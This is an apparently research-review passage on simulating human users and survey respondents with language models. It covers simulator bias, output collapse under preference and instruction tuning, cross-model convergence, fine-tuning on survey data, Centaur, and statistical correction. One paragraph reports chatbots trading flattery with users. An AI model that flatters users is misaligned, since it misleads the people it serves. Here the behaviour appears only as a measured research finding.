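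The error varies between groups of speakers. In "Lost in Simulation", the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human success, averaged across the difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The study recruited no Black speakers of Standard American English or white speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

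Simulated users also give higher ratings than people do. When GPT-5.1 and the participants rated how human the agent seemed in the same conversations, GPT-5.1's average rating was higher by more than half the length of the scale.

In PRISM-X, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as people did, but they picked a given person's favorite only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Much of their preference reflected the order of the list rather than quality. They ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 45 percent of the time and the one listed last 7 percent of the time. People only slightly favored the last position.

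The chatbots also behaved differently with simulated users. With people, flattery from either side predicted more flattery from the other in the next turn, but when the user was simulated, more flattery from the user predicted less from the chatbot. A developer who used simulated users to test whether a chatbot and its user encourage each other's flattery, or to train an assistant, could easily miss the problem.

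### Training a model on the human side

Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to play the user. They trained Llama 3 8B, a base model, on 343,951 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, an existing dataset, to write the person's next message rather than the chatbot's. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what each person wanted, so that the new model, UserLM-8b, could learn to pursue a goal without copying its wording. They also added a special token after the chatbot's last reply to teach the model when to end the conversation.

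| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Probability of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (0 to 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |
| Keeping the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | |
| Keeping to the original request when the assistant suggests another | 71.0% | 94.7% | |

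A model trained from the assistant version of Llama was worse at predicting what users write than one trained from the base model. This is what one would expect if post-training causes models to fall back into the assistant's manner.

Naous and colleagues then had UserLM-8b and GPT-4o each play a user asking a GPT-4o assistant for help with 65 math and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6 percent with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4 percent with UserLM-8b. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but the experiment had no human users, so it only shows that the two simulators differ. UserLM-8b also left out about a quarter of the information in the task and often added demands, such as a specific function name. Real users also omit details and add demands, but nobody measured whether they do so as much.

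The studies that did include real users disagree about UserLM-8b. Liu and colleagues found it the closest to real users on most measures. For example, they sorted users' messages by the kind of feedback they gave the chatbot. Matching the real proportions would require relabeling 7 percent of UserLM-8b's feedback, compared with 25 to 45 percent for the prompted models. But the test somewhat favored UserLM-8b, because some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. Its messages were also short partly because the software rejected any longer than 25 words. Its vocabulary was too repetitive, scoring 21 on an index of variety, while real users scored 59 and the prompted models scored over 110.

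UserLM-8b did badly on τ-bench, scoring 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below GPT-4o, and putting nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes into each turn as people did. It also sometimes took the agent's role, opening with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent". This may be because it learned from people talking to ChatGPT, who might well introduce themselves that way before asking for help with an email, and saw few examples of customers talking to a shop. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realism, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is lifelike.

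### Asking for less politeness

A simpler remedy is to change the simulator's prompt. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use words like "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice per conversation. The average gap between simulated and human success fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans. It grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. Some of these changes may be noise, because the researchers recalculated the difficulty levels from five new runs per task, and some tasks would have changed level even with the old prompt.

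Giving the simulated customer a local name and city had equally mixed effects. The gap shrank by 7.9 points for Indians, barely changed for Nigerians and grew by 8.6 for Kenyans.

Zhou and colleagues tried a broader prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get annoyed when things went wrong. Politeness markers fell from 44 to 28 percent of turns, still well above the 11 percent for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people, and the simulator showed no more emotion than before. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It also used dashes in 73 percent of turns, up from 59, while people used them in fewer than 2 percent.

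## How preference training narrows a model's answers

Preference training can produce stock answers because it favors whatever judges rate highly, and a judge who sees one or two answers at a time can't tell that the model gives everyone the same one. Learning to predict text should not produce stock answers by itself. Telling the model to avoid them doesn't undo the training that produced them, just as telling a simulated customer to be less polite doesn't undo the training that made it polite.

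### The mathematics of the narrowing

Take a single prompt, and let π_ref(y) be the probability of answer y before preference training. The reward r(y) is a score that predicts how highly judges would rate that answer. If developers maximized the average reward and nothing else, the best model would always give the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which they call the reference model. The new probabilities π(y) then maximize

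Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, which is 0 if training changes nothing. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Its worth is the derivative, r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

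π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to one. Direct preference optimization, a popular method, is designed to reach the same optimum. It learns from pairs of better and worse answers without computing r separately.

If the judges like all the answers equally, the exponential is the same for each and the model keeps its original variety. But a small β magnifies small differences. Suppose the reference model gives three answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and the first scores 0.1 higher than the others. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the weight of the first answer relative to the others by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises to 88 percent.

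Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a further cause, which they call typicality bias: judges may like an answer partly because it is familiar. They write the reward as r(y) = u(y) + α log π_ref(y), where u(y) is how useful the answer really is and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

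π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

The model's answers now narrow even when all of them are equally useful. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by that sum gives new shares of about 78, 17 and 5 percent. If the answers were opinions, one held by a fifth of the public would make up only a twentieth of the model's answers.

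Cubing the probabilities is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/3. For answers one token long, a temperature of 3 should therefore restore the original shares. This has worked much less well in tests on simulated respondents, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. The formula also keeps equally useful answers in the same order of probability. In the study by Li and colleagues, two models settled on a view of abortion that only 23 percent of people held. Typicality bias could have produced that result only if the reference model already favored that view.

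### Evidence that judges favor familiar text

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5. Both estimates have a margin of 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

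We cannot tell from these values how much any particular model narrows, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the tokens of an answer, whereas the formula uses the whole answer, and the exponent also depends on β. The exponent of 3 above is only an illustration. Some of the measured α may also reflect good judgment, because when two answers are equally correct but one is clumsily written, the clumsy one is likely to be both less probable and less helpful, and judges are right to rate it lower.

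West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had people compare four-line poems by Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, with poems by two assistants built on it. On each of four topics, the base model wrote the poem people judged most original, but never the one they judged most pleasant. People's preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The study was small, with only 15 poems per topic, and a pleasant poem isn't necessarily a familiar one. Still, developers who train on preferences like these will get pleasant poems.

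### What each stage of training removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) credits Robert Kirk and colleagues with an early finding, from 2023, that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Later researchers could be more precise about when the variety disappears, because a few developers now publish a copy of their model after each stage of post-training.

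West and Potts asked Llama 3.1 and four assistants built on it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. The base model's numbers were spread fairly evenly, with 7 slightly more common. The assistants' numbers deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much by a standard measure, and Meta's own assistant gave 7 most of the time. Adjusting the temperature did not remove this unevenness.

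When asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four larger assistants avoided repeats and so spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did. Ten truly random numbers in this range most often contain three repeats. The base model's lists also most often contained three, while the assistants' lists most often contained none. Avoiding repeats usually can't even out a silicon sample, because each simulated person answers in a separate run that doesn't include the others' answers.

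The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that used the models' probabilities to always search the most likely hiding spot. A player's score is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, and a perfectly random player would average 71.4.

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model, through two versions of its post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used a much simpler test, which asked for a one-word answer in each of 96 categories with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh measured variety as entropy in bits, where 1 bit corresponds to two equally likely answers and 3 bits to eight.

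The last stage in the table is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Higher values mean more variety.

| Measure | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems (Zhang and colleagues) | Tülu 3 70B | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | |
| Hide-and-seek score (West and Potts) | Tülu 3 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |
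| Variety of meaning, base = 100 (Karouzos and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Variety of meaning, base = 100 (Karouzos and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B Think | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Entropy of one-word answers (Parikh) | Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Entropy of one-word answers (Parikh) | Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

In every row, instruction tuning removed more variety than preference training did. For the poems, instruction tuning accounted for 71 percent of the drop. This counts against the explanation based on judges' tastes, because instruction tuning involves no judges.

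Some of the drop at this stage is also an artifact, because a base model's failures to answer count as variety.

The choice of examples seems to matter a good deal. Olmo 3's developers instruction-tuned its Think version on about 2.3 million answers, with reasoning, written by two other models. They then made the Instruct version by training the resulting model on 2.2 million further examples from more sources. This second round restored a median of 40 percent of the variety that the first had removed. The larger number of sources may not explain the recovery, because the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the second leaving out the reasoning.

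The RL-Zero models skipped instruction tuning and preference training and were trained directly on checkable tasks. They kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average, so optimizing for a reward doesn't always narrow a model much. But they may have kept their variety in story writing just because their training didn't reward stories. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, whereas the fully trained assistants' stories won more than 97 percent of comparisons.

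*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a paper on the reuse of names like Elara and Elias in stories, describes work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and preference training reduced it. After preference training, the model's answers all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Others place the loss of variety at instruction tuning.

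Losing variety is sometimes an improvement, because some of the lost answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems, so most of what disappeared there was errors. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83 percent remained, so errors made up only a small part of that loss. Opinion questions have no wrong answers to remove, yet the Think model lost 78 percent of its variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects.

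The loss of variety is easy to miss when looking only at wording. On story prompts, the finished Think model varied its phrasing more than the base model did, but its stories were much the same in content. A measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Part of the narrowing also depends on how people prompt the finished model. Assistants normally receive their input inside a chat template, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models' answers vary significantly less in meaning and topic with these templates than with a plainer prompt.

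These tests used poems, games and single words, and simulated survey respondents could behave differently. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that researchers usually blame poor simulated samples on gaps in the training data or on social biases acquired in post-training, but that a more immediate cause is that an instruction-tuned model can barely draw at random. The same model may describe the right distribution if asked. According to related work cited in *Sample What You Say* (2026), the collapse onto one answer gets worse at every stage of post-training. The gap between describing and sampling would help to explain why an assistant can know that a tenth of Americans oppose all abortion and still never answer as one of them. It is also why asking for several answers with their probabilities, the method behind the name "Verbalized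 Sampling", recovers some of the variety.

### Different models, the same answers

One might hope to restore the variety by mixing models from different companies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times. They scored pairs of answers by cosine similarity. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was still 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." (Those two were at least siblings.)

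These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of how similar the answers are. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8.

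In the original data, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so the excess is real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had collected human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same may be imitating us faithfully. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect some human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

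Their other objection concerns the best-known result in "Artificial Hivemind", that metaphors about time from 25 models fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. When they labeled answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90 percent used a river and only 3 percent used weaving. They are right that this isn't two clusters. But one image in 90 percent of answers is hardly a sign of variety. A better defense of the models is that time was among the least varied of twelve topics they tested. (The current version of "Artificial Hivemind" is more cautious, and describes only two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot.)

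Parikh's census avoids the difficulty with similarity scores, because two one-word answers either match or don't. Between July and October 2026, he gave the 96 prompts to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees named, and "hammer" made up 95 percent of the tools. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the replies. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46 percent of the replies were "serendipity".

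The census also includes a human comparison for 20 of the categories. Psychologists had earlier asked American students to list examples of each, and Parikh used each student's first answer.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Effective number of answers, one vote per model or person, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

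The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66 percent of the students named the United States, while the models gave a wider mix that included Japan, France and Canada. The comparison is rough because the students were making lists and answered around 2004, but a more varied group of people would probably have widened the gap.

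The census gave the models no personas, so it doesn't measure how varied simulated people would be. Still, its results make it less surprising that Verasight gained nothing by combining GPT with Claude. Even when models avoid the usual answer, they tend to give the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were mustard. Asking for an unusual fruit made the answers a little more varied, but 44 percent were durian.

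Newer models are not consistently worse. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers over successive releases, while several of the latest Claude models moved away from them. Parikh found no overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

### What the base model already favored

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the uniformity begins in pretraining, the initial training on text, and that post-training reveals and strengthens it. They gave four open models the requests from "Artificial Hivemind" and measured how similar the answers were. Similarity was already 0.71–0.81 after instruction tuning, and preference training raised it to 0.80–0.84, which they describe as a modest change.

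The comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues changes how these figures should be read. After instruction tuning, the two Tülu models scored 0.71 and 0.73, about the same as answers that express different ideas. Preference training then raised their scores to 0.80 and 0.82, so much of their measurable convergence came at that stage. The two Olmo models already scored 0.79 and 0.81 before preference training, so the argument holds up better for them.

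The experiments by Fortier and colleagues are more convincing. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test. The model still produced some images more often than others, such as a river for time, and the most common image for each topic appeared in an average of 39 percent of answers. When they added one example per topic that used the most common image, this rose to 69 percent. When the added example used a strange image instead, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model never copied it.

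They conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. That is a little too strong, because the model did come to favor the sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies of the example. Developers train on millions of examples, in which a phrase can easily occur seven times.

Fortier and colleagues also found stock answers in base models with no post-training. Llama's base model gave varied metaphors when it completed a sentence about time. But when the text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief instead, in 85 and 76 percent of cases. A base model can evidently imitate many writers, and an assistant is one of the more predictable ones. These results cover metaphors on five topics, so they may not carry over to opinions.

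The census supports the same conclusion with a broader set of questions. Parikh took the six most popular answers in each category and checked which one a base model gave the highest probability. It was the most popular answer overall in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. The most popular answer was usually not the most common word in ordinary text, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the ranking.

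For Olmo 3.1 32B, the favorite came first in 68 percent of categories both before and after instruction tuning. But tuning raised the favorite's average share of the probability among the half-dozen popular answers from 44 to 58 percent. An even split would give it about 17 percent, so by this measure roughly two-thirds of the concentration was there before any post-training.

In the answers the models actually gave, the base model chose the overall favorite 23 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model chose it 54 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of post-training, because the base model sometimes didn't answer the question. The 44 percent figure understates the effect, because it excludes every answer outside the six or so most popular, and those rare answers are the ones that matter most for simulating a public.

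So pretraining mostly determines which answer the model favors, and post-training strongly influences how rarely it gives any other. But post-training sometimes changes which answer the model favors, too. Olmo's base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the model picked it 14 percent of the time after instruction tuning, 7 percent after preference training, and 2 percent after the last stage.

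How much post-training narrows a model also depends on the developer's recipe. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and V3.2 did so in 7.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared four base models with their assistant versions on 24 features of style, such as headings and the phrase "delve into". In three of the four pairs, the assistant version departed from human writing more than twice as much as the base model did. Mahapatra claims that post-training makes no difference to style because the overall change was not statistically significant, but four pairs are far too few to show this.

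Even a base model's preferences may not come only from human writers. Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all date from 2024 or later, so their training data probably includes a good deal of text written by earlier assistants. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suspect this may be because it saw more assistant-style text in pretraining.

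## What human data and statistical correction can recover

Attempts to repair these failures also test whether post-training only hides what a model has learned about human variety, or whether the model never learned who disagrees with whom. In the first case, a little human data should be enough to restore that variety, but the second will need much more.

The effect of further training depends heavily on whose words the model learns from. Training on fictional characters made simulated populations less varied, while training on real users' messages made UserLM-8b's imitation of users more natural. Survey answers are the obvious training material for a model meant to imitate survey respondents.

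### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions from two US surveys with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners. They trained four base models on the 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's panel. For each question and group, training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's answers and the model's probabilities, which penalizes stock answers. If 10 percent of a group chose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, that answer alone adds 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.001), or about 0.46, to the divergence.

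In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on individual answers instead. Their dataset had 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 US experiments, and they kept 40 of the experiments for testing.

Both studies measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that would have to move by how far they would have to go. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving a tenth of the answers from one end to the other gives a distance of 0.1. The last column of the table shows the distance between the human answers and a random resample of them, which is roughly the lowest distance a model could achieve.

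| Training data and model | Tested on | Before training | After training | All options equally likely | People, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubPOP, Llama 3 70B | New topics, Pew | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.178 | 0.031 |
| SubPOP, Llama 3 70B | General Social Survey | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.208 | 0.033 |
| Experiments, Qwen2.5 14B | New experiments | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| Experiments, Llama 3 8B | New treatments in familiar experiments | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
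| Experiments, Llama 3 8B | New questions in familiar experiments | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.086 |

The gains carry over to new questions. Suh and colleagues report improvements of up to 46 percent, though their published averages for the four models work out to 32 to 40 percent on the new Pew topics and 34 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey. The remaining distance is still about three times what resampling people would produce. They estimate that 25 times as much data would bring the distance for Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models, down to 0.07.

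The gains also carry over to new groups. SubPOP's training data contained no age groups, yet training closed about 45 percent of the gap between Llama 2 7B's predictions for age groups and the resampling figure, compared with 47 percent for the groups it had trained on. The model also got better at using the label in the prompt. After training, its predictions for one level of education were closer to the real answers of people with similar schooling than to those of people with very different schooling, which was not true before.

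But SubPOP describes each group by a single trait. Suh and colleagues leave open whether the training helps with combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, and how well the model would follow changes in opinion over time. Following those changes would presumably take new surveys.

In the study by Kolluri and colleagues, ordinary training lowered individual accuracy on new experiments from 72.9 to 69.5 percent but brought the overall distribution of answers closer to people's. The drop in accuracy is less worrying than it sounds because accuracy favors stock answers. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization on the same data, treating a person's real answer as better than one from somebody with a different profile. Accuracy rose to 74.0 percent, but the distance between the distributions fell only to 0.181. Preference training apparently produces less variety than ordinary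 training even when the preferred answers are real people's.

For new treatments, the trained model came closer to the human answers than a resample did. This may be because the treatments barely changed what people said, in which case a model can score well by repeating the answers it learned from the experiment's other treatments. Researchers run experiments to measure the difference between treatments, and a model can match each distribution well and still get this difference wrong. All the data come from Americans answering closed questions.

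### Centaur and its critics

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which did no better than ordinary Llama on the reworded moral scenarios. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained this 70-billion-parameter model to predict each next choice in transcripts of experiments, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On these participants' choices, Centaur's average penalty, calculated as for a base model, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 percent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the psychologists' models.

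Centaur also beat Llama on an experiment with a new cover story, a gambling task with three options instead of two, and logical reasoning, which was not in its training data.

Researchers disagree about whether Centaur uses the task description at all. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last choice, and a model could predict them from those patterns alone. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the prompt contained only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks, although it did best with the original instructions.

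The instruction to answer J is not a very fair test. The rest of the prompt showed a participant who was plainly not following it, so a good predictor of that participant should have ignored it too.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a better test of whether models use the content of the task. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with generic placeholders, keeping the choices and the layout of the text. This removed 75.7 percent of the models' gain from training, and their performance fell below chance. The models therefore did use the content of the task, at least in experiments like those they had trained on.

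All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new experiments. The best untrained model, Qwen3 14B, was larger than most of the trained ones, so this is a demanding comparison. Size hardly mattered for familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, but it mattered a good deal for new ones. The models mostly learned how people behave in the particular experiments they were trained on.

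A more serious objection for anyone who wants a simulated participant is that a model can predict people's choices well but behave differently from them when it makes its own. Suppose somebody picks the left slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a simulation that follows this rule never switches. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play such a game based on its own earlier choices. It adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more naturally.

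Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in a gambling task that tests how people explore. It earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more choices left, and its choices didn't improve over the game the way people's do. The two results are compatible on earnings, since a player can match people's scores without making choices as they do, but they are harder to reconcile on exploration.

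It is also unclear how much the special training adds. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one well-known learning task, and these models matched people's behavior about as well as Centaur did. According to Science (2025), critics complained that Centaur could recall far too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times, which seems similar to the simulated crowd knowing the melting point of aluminum.

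Much of the remaining argument is about whether Centaur explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. That is a fair criticism of a theory of psychology, but a firm that wants to predict its customers' behavior could accept that limitation.

### How far thirty people go

Few researchers have millions of answers about their subject, but many could afford a small pilot study. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested whether fine-tuning on that little data would make a model's answers more varied. They used an unpublished dataset in which 929 Americans played robbers choosing between two beaches with buried treasure. A queen announced where she had put new security, but she could be lying. The participants estimated the chances that it was at the first beach, the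 second or both, and then robbed one beach or gave up. The smallest training sets each contained about 30 people from one of the experiment's eight versions.

| | Different sets of beliefs | Significant effects recovered, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 340 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1, no training | 19 | 2 |
| About 30 people, balanced by ethnicity | 244 | 5 |
| About 30 people, drawn at random | 374 | 0 |
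| A quarter of the people in four versions, balanced | 278 | 10 |

Without training on human data, GPT-4.1 gave only 19 different sets of beliefs in 929 runs and never gave up the robbery. Training on data from thirty people was enough to remove this fault, the most obvious one. Training on any of the samples at least halved the distance between simulated and human beliefs for every ethnic group.

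The results in the last column are much less encouraging. It counts how many of the statistically significant relationships in the human data, such as whether a belief about security predicts a decision, the simulated data reproduced with the right sign. Only 8 of the 13 relationships could be tested for the untrained model, because the others require some robbers to give up and none of its simulated robbers did. The model trained on the sample that produced the most variety reproduced none of the relationships. Its simulated robbers disagreed with each other about as much as real people do, but for different reasons. Even the best model missed three of the relationships and produced three that were not in the human data.

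Some of the behavior became realistic with more data. Untrained GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it considered more likely to be guarded. People did this about 25 percent of the time, and models trained on a quarter of the participants in all eight versions did it 24 percent of the time. Balancing the sample by ethnicity made this choice more realistic, but it did not consistently make the simulated beliefs of minority participants more accurate. This is one experiment with one model, so the figure of 30 may not hold elsewhere.

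Researchers can also use a small sample to improve the prompt without changing the model. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used 20 people's decisions about 20 products to find out which of their other survey answers mattered. The procedure selected seven questions about spending restraint and a taste for unusual brands, and produced rules for applying the answers. With these, GPT-5.4-nano predicted whether 30 other people would buy 20 other products with 62 percent accuracy, up from 57 percent with the full survey history. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and people gave the same answer 85 percent of the time when asked again, so the model still missed most of what was predictable in their decisions.

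### Correcting the average afterwards

Researchers can also leave the simulated answers as they are and correct the overall estimate, which statisticians call rectification. Suppose 70 percent of a large simulated population says yes. Researchers ask 100 real people, and 58 percent say yes. The model had predicted 68 percent for those 100 people, which was 10 points too high, so the corrected figure for the population is 70 − 10 = 60 percent.

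One could simply report the 58 percent. But the model expected these 100 people to say yes slightly less often than the whole population, 68 percent compared with 70, so the sample may lean a little toward no. The correction allows for that. More generally, the estimate is

λM + (h − λm)

where M is the model's figure for everyone, m is its figure for the sample, h is the human figure for the sample, and λ is the weight given to the model. A weight of 1 gives 60 percent, and a weight of 0 gives 58 percent and ignores the model.

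The right weight for the model's answers, λ, depends on how well the model tells people apart. With a very large simulated population, the variance of the estimate is Var(y − λŷ) / n, where y is a person's answer, ŷ is the model's answer for that person and n is the size of the human sample. Suppose the model's answers are uncorrelated with people's. With full weight (λ = 1), the two variances add up to 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.46, and the standard error is 6.8 points. The 100 people alone would give 4.9 points, so using the model this way makes the estimate less precise. In this example, full weight helps only if the correlation between the model's answers and people's is above about 0.47.

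In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated. With the best choice of λ, a correlation of ρ reduces the variance by a share of ρ², which here is 4 percent. The whole simulation would improve precision about as much as adding four respondents to a sample of 100.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tried this on three real questions: how many calories Americans eat in a day, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers used four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini, and 100 human answers. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true mean.

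| How the model produced its answers | No correction | Correction, full weight | Correction, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic facts | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Training on SubPOP | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| Training on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

Rectification brought the error to around 5 percent or less, the study's main result. The percentages depend on how the answers are numbered (on the question about parents, "Not sure" counted as a 6). But the best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. At a weight of 0.2, the worked example gives 58.4 percent, almost exactly what the 100 people said. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from their answers. The simulation increased the effective size of the human sample by 1 to 14 percent, but correction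 at full weight reduced it.

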